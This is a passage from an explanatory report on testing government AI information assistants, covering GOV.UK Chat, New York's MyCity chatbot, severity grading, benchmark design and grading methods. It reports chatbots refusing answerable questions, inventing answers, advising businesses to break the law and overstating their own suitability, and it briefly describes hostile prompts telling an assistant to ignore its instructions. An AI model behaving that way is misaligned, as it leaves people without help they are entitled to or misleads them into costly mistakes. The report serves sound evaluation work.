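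Counting every attempt makes the assistant look better because 50 more people get a correct answer, but 22 more get a wrong one. If going without an answer does no harm, the assistant does more good overall only if a wrong answer does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (50 ÷ 22). The calculation can also include Propel's point about refusals. If going without an answer does a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good, preventing that outcome for 72 people is equivalent to giving another 18 correct answers, and the break-even point rises to about 3.1 (68 ÷ 22). A wrong answer that costs someone a year's grant could easily do more harm than either figure allows.

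### Comparing whole services

Critics object that an adviser does much more than supply an answer. Bearing & Course Advisory points out that an adviser can ask for missing information, recognise an exception, look at the caller's file or refer the case to a specialist. It cites a question about tax-free childcare, reportedly put to GOV.UK Chat by someone whose income was about to rise from £99,000 to £100,000. Chat replied that the person would remain eligible, without mentioning the £100,000 limit or asking about other income that might count towards it. The tax expert Dan Neidle has also criticised Chat's tax answers, but DSIT told National Technology News, in *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*, that the chatbot's responses to his questions were appropriate.

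Advisers do not always use these advantages. IRS staff have a tool that takes them through a series of questions and produces an answer for the taxpayer's situation. Managers require them to use it for tax law questions, but TIGTA found that they did not always use it. A test with hidden facts measures how often advisers ask, which is more informative than assuming they will.

The objection is still a good reason to compare whole services, following each person from first question to final result. In the heating-grant test, the 48 people whom the assistant refused could ring the helpline. If they fared as well as other callers, about 29 would get a correct answer, 5 a wrong one and 14 none. The assistant and helpline together would then give 317 of the 400 people a correct answer and 69 a wrong one, compared with 238 and 42 for the helpline alone.

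These estimates depend on how the two services affect each other. People whose questions the assistant refuses may have harder questions than most callers, and so do worse. But fewer calls should mean shorter queues. GDS found that some pilot users wanted an adviser with access to their personal information, and is working on a way to pass people to departmental staff within the same chat. If a government cuts helpline staff because it has an assistant, it will need to repeat the comparison with the reduced helpline.

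An inaccurate assistant can also look good next to a bad helpline. One that got half of all individual tax questions wrong would be far more accurate than the Canadian agents, who got 17% right. In CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), specialists called it risky for the tax agency to turn to AI while its staff struggled to give accurate information. The agency was already expanding its generative AI chatbot from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's statement to a parliamentary committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025).

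A thorough comparison would therefore include an improved helpline, with better training and tools. At the IRS, getting staff to use the software they already have might prevent many errors without any chatbot. Supporters of a launch can reply that such improvements may not happen. The Auditor General found problems with Canadian agents' answers to general tax questions in 2017, eight years before the test in which agents got 17% right.

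## The case for letting the most harmful errors decide

An accuracy score and a comparison with a helpline both add all the answers together, so enough good answers can make up for a few terrible ones. People who would let the most harmful errors decide reject that trade. If a city's chatbot tells a landlord he may lock out a tenant, the tenant gains nothing from the hundred other people who learned how to renew a licence. On this view, if tests show an assistant gives answers that would lead people to break the law or lose serious money, the organisation should hold back the launch or stop the assistant from answering questions on that topic.

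The tenant in this example never used the chatbot. Someone who asks it a question may accept the risk of a wrong answer to get a quick one. But when the user is a landlord or an employer, much of the harm falls on tenants and staff who did not choose that risk.

A government may fine people who act on a wrong answer from its own assistant. According to Which?, people who act on a wrong answer about tax from GOV.UK Chat still owe the tax and may face a penalty. The UK tax authority, HMRC, may have to honour its own incorrect advice, but only if the taxpayer had good reason to trust it and collecting the money would be unfair enough to count as an abuse of power. Which? thinks an error by Chat is unlikely to excuse anyone from a penalty, because Chat repeatedly tells users to check the official guidance.

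### What MyCity's chatbot told businesses

New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced the MyCity chatbot on 16 October 2023, along with a plan for evaluating the risks of the city's AI tools. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) describes the chatbot as a pilot that would give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, including on how to avoid violations and fines. A business owner could reasonably take that as an invitation to ask the chatbot what the law requires.

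In March 2024 The Markup published the results of its own tests in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot and found more errors in its answers about housing. The table includes her findings on lockouts and rent.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No. | They must, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. |
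| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes. | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days. |
| Does the law limit residential rents? | No. | It limits them for the city's many rent-stabilised homes. |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes. | No, under a city law of 2020. |
| May a funeral business conceal its prices? | It suggested so. | Federal rules forbid it. |

The chatbot also gave employers wrong information about their workers' tips. Its answers varied, and it once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. But when ten members of The Markup's staff each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A landlord or restaurant owner might well ask these basic questions, and a tester with a list of the city's best-known business laws would have found several of the errors in an afternoon.

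Black said that if the city could not run the chatbot responsibly and accurately, "it should be taken down". Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade association for restaurants and bars, wanted the city to fix it as soon as possible. The city left it online, and a few days later it was still suggesting that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

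### The city's defence

Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but argued that a new technology improves when people use it and report its faults. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the online map service MapQuest in its early days, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*. A spokesperson for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which ran the chatbot, said the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers while disclosing the risks.

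Some evidence supports this argument. Real users exposed faults in GOV.UK Chat that its developers' tests had missed. The grave errors made by New York's MyCity chatbot may also have reached few people. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the City Council that his staff had checked every time someone asked one of the reported questions. He said they had found very few wrong answers beyond the reported cases, but he gave no figures. The Markup found it hard to tell whether anyone had acted on the false information.

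But a team can learn from use only if it notices the errors. MyCity's chatbot had been public for five months, with a feedback form, before journalists exposed its answers on vouchers and cash. A landlord who likes being told he can turn away tenants with vouchers has no reason to report the answer. GDS addressed this problem by limiting its pilots and having reviewers grade the answers, while New York opened its pilot to everyone. At a hearing in October 2024, a council member asked what tests had preceded the launch, and the OTI official there, Alex Foard, did not know (citymeetings.nyc, *Council Member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024).

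The city first responded by strengthening the chatbot's disclaimer. The chatbot's page had carried a small note that it might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased" content. After the investigation, the city changed the page to describe the chatbot as a beta product and warn visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes. The new disclaimer also conflicted with the chatbot's purpose, which was to help businesses comply with regulations.

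The answers did improve in some respects. In the summer of 2024, the city replaced GPT-3.5, the language model behind the chatbot, with GPT-4 and added controls to make the chatbot decline questions outside its scope. That September, a council member told Fraser that people had received inaccurate information about permits the week before. By early 2026, according to The Markup, the city had improved some answers but also seemed to have limited the kinds of questions the chatbot would answer.

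### The Comptroller's audit

The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, examined the whole MyCity programme in the *Audit Report* on MyCity, published on 30 December 2025. The chatbot was a small part of the programme, and by then the city had extended it from business rules to general city services.

Most of the auditors' examples are of refusals and inconsistency. When they asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave useful information about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", and results changed depending on whether the user typed "NYC" or "nyc". OTI's own review listed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered, 23 of which the chatbot had not answered.

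The auditors and OTI also disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller printed with the audit, OTI put accuracy at 95–99%, with "nearly zero hallucinations". The auditors objected that OTI had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. With the larger number of questions as the denominator, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. OTI had also left out answers it classed as having room for improvement.

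User feedback produced an even wider gap. OTI reported that about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback, while the auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative. Both figures seem to come from the same 50 negative ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 answers, so 50 negative ratings were 71% of all ratings but just over 2% of all questions. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many answers were wrong, because unhappy users are probably more likely to leave a rating, and users who believe a wrong answer don't know to complain about it.

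OTI rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one for structured tests to find inaccurate and inconsistent answers. It replied that it already ran such tests and reviewed the chatbot's answers every week. As evidence, it supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which was too brief for the auditors to tell whether anyone had checked for inaccurate answers. OTI also accused the auditors of relying on isolated examples "without proportional context".

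That complaint is fair as a defence of the average, since a handful of bad answers cannot show that accuracy is below 95%. But someone worried about illegal lockouts would learn little from either side's figures, because an assistant with 95% accuracy could still get every question about lockouts wrong if few people ask about them. The auditors retested answers reported in the press, but their published examples include no advice to break the law. The worst answers may well have gone by 2025, with many needless refusals as a result. OTI counted any false answer as a hallucination, so its claim of nearly zero hallucinations, if correct, also suggests that most of the remaining failures were refusals or omissions.

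Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first report of illegal advice. The official reason was the budget, but the harmful answers contributed to the removal, because a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving.

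### A wrong answer about a house

GOV.UK Chat is a much better assistant than MyCity's was, but it can also make errors that would cost someone a lot of money. In May 2026 the British Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked it a series of common tax questions. One was whether a person with £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return. Chat correctly said that savings income alone requires a return only if it exceeds £10,000, added that other factors might also require one, and explained how the tax office otherwise collects the tax. The group found the answer comprehensive and useful.

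The group also asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. Chat answered that it would not. But the law generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so a person who gives away a house that has risen in value may owe tax on the gain. The mistake is especially harmful because the giver receives no money to pay the tax with and may not be able to get the house back.

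A third answer was partly right. Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked about repaying a heating payment, and Chat replied that they did not need to. But the charge depends on total taxable income, and £3,000 of other taxable income would put them over the £35,000 threshold. The answer also suggested checking this and linked to the right guidance, but the group worried that some people would read only the first line.

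The group gave no accuracy figure, but its small, tax-only sample suggested that accuracy was below the official 90%. It still did not call for Chat to be withdrawn, but advised people to read the whole answer, follow the links, take screenshots, and consider whether Chat was suitable for complex questions. In July, Tax Adviser published similar advice for professionals, which was to treat Chat's answers as a starting point.

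A strict rule about harmful errors would not require the Government Digital Service (GDS) to withdraw Chat either. GDS could have Chat answer questions about savings interest and direct people who ask about gifts of property to the relevant guidance. GDS already accepts part of the reasoning, since it considers a partial answer or no answer better than a misleading one. It has applied this to translation. According to Which?, Chat does not offer to translate its answers because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations. Removing a whole topic would also fit GDS's rule against patching the answers to particular questions.

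Restricting topics works only if the assistant recognises them. A router that reacts differently to "NYC" and "nyc" could easily miss a question about gifts that never mentions tax, such as "Can I put my house in my sister's name?" Testers therefore need to ask about each excluded topic in many ways and confirm that the assistant declines every time.

### Grading severity

To apply such a rule, an organisation has to define which errors are serious enough to stop a launch. GDS's published criteria do not include severity grades, and neither OTI nor the auditors sorted MyCity's errors by the harm they could do. A four-level scale is enough for most assistants. The one below uses real failures by MyCity's chatbot and GOV.UK Chat as examples.

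| Level | Harm if the person acts on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Hardly any. | MyCity's chatbot could not answer a question about who the mayor was. |
| 2. Moderate | Delay or extra effort, which the person can make up. | It gave no answer about how to apply for childcare. |
| 3. Serious | Loss of money or of a benefit, which the person may be able to recover. | Chat told someone with a £33,000 pension that they need not repay the heating payment, without first asking about other income. |
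| 4. Critical | The person breaks the law, or someone suffers a large or permanent loss. | MyCity's chatbot answered that a landlord could lock out a tenant. |

Two specialists grade each failed answer separately. Each writes down what a person would probably do after reading it, and what would then happen to that person and anyone else affected. This matters because similar mistakes can have very different results. If an assistant wrongly tells someone they qualify for a grant, they apply and the office turns them down, which is usually a level 2 error. If it wrongly tells them they do not qualify, they probably never apply, which makes the error at least level 3.

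The answer about the house shows why one grader is not enough. One specialist might choose level 3, because the tax was due anyway and Chat's error added only a penalty and interest. Another might choose level 4, because without the error the person might never have given the house away. When graders disagree, the team uses the more serious level until a third specialist decides.

The organisation then sets rules for launch before it sees any results. For example, a single level 4 error could bar the assistant from that topic until developers have fixed the cause and the assistant has passed a new set of questions. Level 3 errors could block the launch if they exceed 1% of answers, while level 1 and 2 errors could count only towards the ordinary accuracy score.

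Suppose two assistants each answer 500 test questions and get 450 right.

| Errors | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 35 | 22 |
| Level 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Level 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Level 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Assistant A can launch and Assistant B cannot, although they have the same accuracy. Suppose that 40 of the questions were about housing, and that these produced all four of B's level 4 errors and five of its level 3 errors. Without housing, B has no level 4 errors and four level 3 errors in 460 answers (0.9%), so it can launch with housing excluded. The 8% of people who ask about housing would then have to get their answers elsewhere, although B would have answered most of them correctly.

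An organisation could instead give each severity level a weight and add up the harm, for instance by counting a critical error as 100 minor ones. That would avoid an abrupt cut-off, but developers could then offset another unlawful lockout by correcting 100 minor errors, which is the kind of trade that supporters of this view reject.

### Whether human advisers could pass

Critics reply that a zero-error rule would also bar every human adviser. OTI made a version of this objection when it accused the auditors of exaggerating the gap between its chatbot and "100 percent perfection". Evidence on human advisers partly supports the critics, since US tax office staff got nearly half their answers wrong when auditors visited in 2025.

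This rule is narrower than a ban on all errors, because an assistant can make many minor mistakes and still launch. Human advisers might also pass it, or they might fail badly. It is unclear from the American and Canadian audits, because the auditors did not grade errors by severity. An organisation could find out by having the same specialists grade its helpline's answers on the same scale. If the helpline makes critical errors on a topic more often than the assistant does, blocking the assistant there would leave people worse off, and a rule that ignored this would be hard to defend.

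Supporters of a stricter standard for assistants argue that software can repeat a mistake to everyone who asks, as it did to The Markup's ten testers, while one adviser's mistake affects only that adviser's callers. The difference is real but smaller than it seems. Most wrong answers at US tax offices concerned a single question, which suggests that staff can share a misunderstanding too. Managers can respond to a shared misunderstanding as they would to a repeated software mistake, by telling staff to pass such questions to a specialist until they have had more training.

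A very strict standard can delay a launch, as it did when Alaska's court system built an assistant for people dealing with the estate of someone who has died. "We need to be 100% accurate, and that's really difficult with this technology," the court system's administrative director, Stacey Marz, told NBC News in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. She was content to release other software early and improve it later, but thought this assistant needed a higher standard. The team asked it 91 questions, judged each answer, had the developer make corrections and repeated the process. It then chose 15 key questions for continued checks, according to *Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). A project meant to take three months took well over a year. The team had first wanted the assistant to match the court's human facilitators but lowered its goals before the launch in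 January 2026, according to Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed*.

Asking 91 questions could not show that the assistant was 100% accurate, because a test of any practical size can show only that grave errors are rare. If one critical error blocks a topic, a team that wants to launch has a reason to stop testing early, since each additional question makes finding such an error more likely. The organisation can remove that incentive by fixing the number of questions on each topic in advance and having outsiders write some of them; in New York, a housing lawyer would have been a good choice.

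## Whether the test questions expose the failures that matter

An accuracy score, a comparison with a helpline and a count of critical errors all measure performance only on the questions that testers asked. Suppose a team tests the heating-grant assistant with 200 questions that each give the person's age and the household's total income, and it answers 194 (97%) correctly. The woman with the £19,000 pension doesn't say whether she lives with anyone. None of the test questions leaves household income unclear in this way, so the score doesn't show whether the assistant is likely to answer her correctly.

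The mix of questions also affects the test score. An assistant might be right on 95% of questions about how to apply and 70% of questions about who qualifies. If four-fifths of the test questions are about applying and the rest are about who qualifies, it scores 90%. If real users ask both kinds equally often, its accuracy in service will be 82.5%.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Dalerci and colleagues cite a review that found low construct validity across a sample of 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing language models), and another that found no benchmark suitable for the public sector. They also point out that an American test translated for German civil servants still contains questions about American civics. A public benchmark can help a team shortlist models, but the team needs its own questions to test the assistant.

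### Logs, experts and past errors

Records of real questions, such as chat logs, website searches and helpline notes, show what people ask and how they word it. They don't include correct answers, so experts have to write those. They also leave out everyone who never asked, including people who don't know that a grant exists. A sample of them usually misses rare questions, such as one about locking out a tenant. A new assistant has no logs of its own, so its developers have to use a helpline's, although people explain themselves differently to an adviser than in a text box.

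Specialists can fill some of these gaps by writing cases themselves. A housing lawyer would include the lockout question however rarely people ask it. But specialists tend to state every relevant fact and name the right grant, which makes their questions easier than the public's. They also focus on the mistakes people make, while a language model may fail where no person would, as MyCity's chatbot did with "kid 5 year old". Expert sets are usually small because each case takes time to write and check; Alaska's court system, for example, used 91 questions.

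Some agencies already record the mistakes people make, and testers can write questions about those mistakes. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues did this in *SNAP_scenarios*, a set of 500 questions about SNAP, mainly for California. They chose what to ask about based on how often each type of error appeared in national quality-control data on wrong benefit amounts. Quality-control auditors wrote question templates, which the researchers used to generate more than 3,400 questions. The auditors then chose the most realistic and representative questions, and at least two auditors reviewed every answer.

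This approach concentrates on rules that are known to cause mistakes. But the data cover errors in benefit amounts, so they leave out anyone who wrongly concluded that they were ineligible and never applied. The data also reflect the mistakes of claimants and caseworkers, who rarely invent a form, so a test built only from those mistakes would hardly check whether the assistant makes things up.

### Questions generated from official pages

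A language model can write questions and answers for every page of a government website far more cheaply than experts can. Majithia and colleagues made the 22,066 question-answer pairs in their dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B model wrote about nine pairs per page. For each pair, it invented a persona with an age group, education, occupation, income band, level of digital skill and one of the four UK nations. It then wrote a question this person might ask and a short answer based only on the page. The researchers modelled the phrasing on real forum posts, mostly from Reddit, because models otherwise write stiff questions full of keywords.

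The result covers all 16 topics on the GOV.UK home page and 139 subtopics. But its balance follows the website's structure, so a page that hardly anyone reads counts as much as one that millions use.

Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice, and the researchers used their feedback to refine the generation process. The paper gives no error rate. Even if the checkers had found no errors in the 100 pairs, about 3% of all pairs, or more than 600, could still contain errors. In one of the few pairs printed in the paper, the persona is under 18, owes an employee a tax refund and cannot afford to pay it. The reference answer says the money usually arrives within three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details.

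A bigger problem, even if every pair were flawless, is that a question written from the page that answers it is unusually easy. It tends to share the page's vocabulary, which helps the search. One page is always enough to answer it, whereas a real question may need two, or may cause the search to return last year's page alongside this year's. The answer also always exists, because the researchers told Qwen to ask only about "definite information" and to answer from the page alone. Their published instructions also give the persona's age, region and income band to the model under test, so it seldom has to ask for them.

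The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, concluded from the results that AI is "not brave enough" to admit ignorance. The models had no documents to consult, so the benchmark shows that they rarely abstain when they fail to remember an answer, but it cannot show whether they abstain when no answer exists.

Testers can fix some of this with little effort. They can have someone who has not read the page write the question from the persona. They can delete a fact that the answer depends on. They can also remove a page from the assistant's index and ask its questions again. The assistant should then usually say that it does not know.

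### Which test finds which failure

No single kind of question finds all eight ways of failing the woman with the £19,000 pension.

| Failure | A test that finds it | Tests that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Questions about forms, deadlines or payments that do not exist | Questions whose answers are all on the page; tests of the search alone |
| Claim the source does not support | Open questions, followed by a check of each claim against the retrieved passages | Multiple choice, which leaves no room to add a claim |
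| Omitted condition | Cases in which one condition changes the answer | Groundedness checks; any test whose reference answer omits the same condition |
| Outdated rule | Questions about rules that have just changed | Groundedness checks; questions and answers older than the change |
| Another region's rule | The same question from people in different regions | Questions that all concern one region; checks that the links work |
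| Verdict without a circumstance it depends on | Questions that leave out a deciding fact | Questions that supply every fact |
| Wrong conclusion from a rule correctly stated | Cases just above and just below a limit | Questions about what the rule is; tests of the search alone |
| Needless refusal | Answerable questions in many wordings, including some that sound suspicious | Unanswerable questions and hostile prompts, where declining is correct |

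Testers can look for omissions by listing the conditions on a page and writing a case for each one where only that condition decides the result. For the heating grant, they might use a 64-year-old with a low income, a single 70-year-old with an income of £21,000, and a couple in their seventies whose incomes exceed the limit only when combined. An assistant that ignores the household rule will get the first two right and the couple wrong.

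The reference answer also has to include the condition. If a language model wrote that answer as a short summary of the page, the model may have left out the household rule, and a grader would then mark an incomplete answer as correct.

### Questions with no answer

The most direct way to catch an assistant making things up is to ask about something that does not exist, such as the deadline for form HG2. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used software to fill a database with made-up facts and turn them into documents and questions using templates. No model could have learned these facts in training, and the database showed exactly what the documents left out. Some questions had answers in the documents, while others asked about things that appeared in none of them or about a detail missing from a particular document.

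Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90.2% of the questions whose answers were in a single document, and GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 91.5%. But when the questions were about something absent from the documents, Llama invented an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. A team that asked only answerable questions would have had little reason to prefer either model.

Test results should include the rate of invention separately from the overall score. Adding a few unanswerable questions does not help much if their results are only averaged into that score. If they made up 5% of a test, Llama would score about 88% and GLM about 92%, which would look like a modest difference in quality.

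Roig tested 35 downloadable models, all available by the end of 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the best commercial models now. Even in that group, the best model invented answers to only 1.2% of unanswerable questions, while the median was about 25%. A more lasting finding is that models good at finding facts may still invent answers when the facts are missing. The commercial product that answered nearly every unanswerable question, despite an instruction to decline, is consistent with this.

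Those results are for inputs of 32,000 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 24,000 words. When 26 of the models received 128,000 tokens, their overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, partly because questions that required combining facts across documents became harder with more documents. GLM 4.6 dropped from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 38% at 200,000. An assistant that sends its model a handful of chunks stays far below these lengths. A team that feeds in whole manuals or allows long conversations should test with inputs as long as those it expects in service.

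False premises are harder to notice when part of the question is real. "Now that the limit is £25,000, can I apply with £24,000?" will retrieve the right page, but the assistant has to correct the figure before it answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that people find easy, attributes 8% of wrong answers to models that accepted a false premise or solved a familiar version of the problem instead of the one they were given. People also accept false premises. When the researchers tried out a question about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.

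Testers should count it as a success when a model corrects a mistaken assumption in a question. CitizenQuery-UK instead treats a reply that only points out the mistake as an abstention and leaves it out of the accuracy figures.

### Multiple choice and written answers

Many knowledge tests use multiple choice because software can grade it instantly. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK Health Security Agency, measured how much the format matters. Its benchmark, PubHealthBench, contains 8,090 multiple-choice questions, each with seven options, that a language model generated from 687 public health guidance documents. For a sample of 760 questions, the researchers also removed the options and had the models answer in their own words. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with the guidance.

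| Model | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-4.5 | 92% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 18% |

GPT-4.5 scored one point higher than o1 in multiple choice but 15 points lower in writing. The two small models at the bottom of the table scored about the same in multiple choice but differed in writing.

A list of options gives a model hints and lets it rule out wrong answers. When it writes its own answer, it can also add things. Some written answers failed because they included recommendations that are not in the UK guidance. A few of those may have been sensible advice, so the fall in scores overstates the rise in false statements. All these models are old, and they answered without search. An assistant that can consult the guidance should do much better in both formats. But members of the public do not supply seven options with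 their questions, so a multiple-choice score is a poor substitute for reading what the assistant would write to them.

The multiple-choice format also limits the comparison with people. Volunteers without public health training, using a search engine for about two minutes per question, scored 88%, and the best models scored higher. Harris and colleagues did not give the volunteers the written version, so the result does not show which group would do better when both have to write their own answers.

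Specialists reviewed 800 of the generated questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, even though a model had already filtered out suspect ones. In most of these, another option was as good as the official answer. The researchers estimate that a perfect model would therefore score about 97%. A development team that raises its assistant's score above such a limit may only be teaching it the test's mistakes.

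### Rewording and repetition

An assistant that answers a question correctly once may fail when the question is repeated or reworded. Kelly and colleagues tested for both problems using 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one simple question and three close variations, such as different names or a different order of clauses. They ran every prompt six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each.

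The five best models gave the right answer 96–98% of the time on a single try. They got all 16 tries right in 80.5–92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%.

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figures are higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on every run, and half from prompts it got wrong only on some runs. Repeating a prompt reveals answers that vary between runs, but testers have to try other wordings to find one that always fails. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures in only one of their four wordings, so a tester who tried a single wording would usually have missed the problem.

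An information assistant might well do better than this. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 58% of the prompts include an image, which models handle much less well than text. In the text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 tries right 83–97% of the time. But an assistant with retrieval has an extra source of variation, because rewording a question can change which passages it retrieves.

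Testers can vary a question by replacing the official term with slang or misspelling it, changing the word order, or adding an irrelevant detail. The SNAP dataset makes this easier by marking which of a person's characteristics can change without affecting the correct answer. Testers can generate thousands more questions from its 500 without asking an expert to write new answers. Comparing an assistant's answers can also reveal errors without a reference answer. If the assistant tells a man that he qualifies and a woman in the same position that she does not, at least one answer is wrong.

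An assistant can give consistent answers that are wrong. The Markup's ten testers all got the same wrong answer about housing vouchers. Developers can make an assistant more consistent by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, but it may then repeat the same mistakes more consistently too. Roig found that a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the setups tested, but that a higher temperature produced less fabrication in 53%.

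Asking 200 questions in four wordings each, and running each wording four times, would produce 3,200 answers to grade. A team that cannot grade that many can limit the repetition to the questions on which a wrong answer would do the most harm.

### Testing the search on its own

When an answer is wrong, developers need to know whether the search or the writing failed. To test the search alone, an expert marks the passages that a correct answer needs, and software checks whether the search returns them. Answering the woman's question requires both the income limit and the definition of a household, so a search that returns only one of them fails. The expert can also mark passages that should not appear, such as the neighbouring region's page.

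To test the writing alone, developers skip the search and give the model the right passages. If the search finds everything needed for 80% of questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly, about 76% of all questions will get a correct answer based on the right material (0.80 × 0.95). In that case, developers would gain far more from improving the search than from improving the model. They still need to test whole answers, because a test of one part misses failures in the other, such as a deadline the model invents or a page the search fails to find.

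Questions generated from official pages are especially misleading in a search test because they closely resemble the text of the page. Almost any search would find the page from "Am I eligible for the heating grant?" People may be more likely to type something like "im 70 and cant pay the gas", which does not resemble the page's text.

### Hostile prompts

A hostile prompt is an attempt to make the assistant misbehave, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions or by putting a forbidden request inside a story. GOV.UK Chat blocked every such attempt in its pilots, but testing with hostile prompts would not have found MyCity's worst answers, which reporters got by asking plain questions about the law.

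A test with only hostile prompts also rewards an assistant for refusing too much. Testers can avoid this by pairing each hostile prompt with a harmless question in similar words. For example, the assistant should decline to help with "How do I hide income from the benefits office?" but answer "Which income do I not have to report to the benefits office?" Some strong models still refuse harmless requests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, where every prompt is harmless, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, while the models from OpenAI and Google never refused.

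### Keeping the questions hidden

Testers keep some questions hidden so that models cannot learn the answers in training and developers cannot tune an assistant to those questions. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 prompts private, and Gosciak and colleagues hold back another 270 SNAP questions for anyone who suspects that a model has seen the main set. Roig's method avoids this problem because its software can generate new fictional documents for each test.

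A launch team can divide its questions at random, giving half to the developers and the other half to someone outside the development team. The developers test the assistant on their half after every change. The keeper of the hidden half runs it only before a wider release, and reports the score and the types of failure without revealing the questions. If the assistant scores 94% on several hundred visible questions and 86% on as many hidden ones, the developers have probably fitted it to the questions they could see. The keeper has to replace any hidden question the developers have seen.

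Keeping test questions hidden does not make up for choosing them badly. If the same language model generated the visible and hidden halves of the test from the same pages, neither half will contain questions that the pages don't answer, and the scores on the two halves may match even though both are too high. Some of the hidden questions should come from different authors.

A published sample can represent the hidden questions well. Kelly and colleagues released 112 prompts, a fifth of the full set, and models ranked in nearly the same order on the sample as on the full set (a correlation of 0.97). The match is partly due to overlap, since the full set includes the sample.

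Whoever keeps the hidden questions also has to keep the reference answers up to date. In May, a tester using an answer written in March, before the limit changed to £20,000, would mark the correct limit as wrong.

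## Whether the graders score answers correctly

Even when the reference answers are up to date, a score can be wrong because the graders make mistakes. If they fail 10% of correct answers and pass 20% of wrong ones, an assistant that is 90% accurate will score 83% (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20). Its developers may then spend weeks looking for faults it doesn't have.

Testers usually grade a written answer either by splitting it into single claims and checking each one, or by checking the whole answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to that question must meet. People can do either, but few teams have specialists with time to read thousands of answers, so a model judge often does most of the grading.

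### Splitting an answer into claims

For CitizenQuery-UK, Majithia and colleagues adapted FActScore, an earlier method that checks each claim against a text such as a Wikipedia article. They used a language model to split each reference answer into facts, and each answer under test into claims. A model judge then marked a claim as supported if the reference answer backed it up. From the counts they calculated precision and recall, which GDS also measures, and a score that combines the two:

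- **Precision** is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the answer.
- **Recall@K** is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of facts in the reference answer. It cannot exceed 1.
- **F1@K** is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

Suppose the reference answer about the heating grant has five facts: the grant is for people over 65, the income limit is £20,000, the limit applies to annual income, it covers the household's combined income, and it rose on 1 April. An assistant makes eight claims, and the reference answer supports four of them. Precision is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50, recall is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, and F1@K is 0.62.

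The table compares that answer with four others.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall@K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five facts and nothing else | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four facts and four unsupported claims | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| All five facts and two true details that the reference answer lacks | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Every fact except the household rule | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
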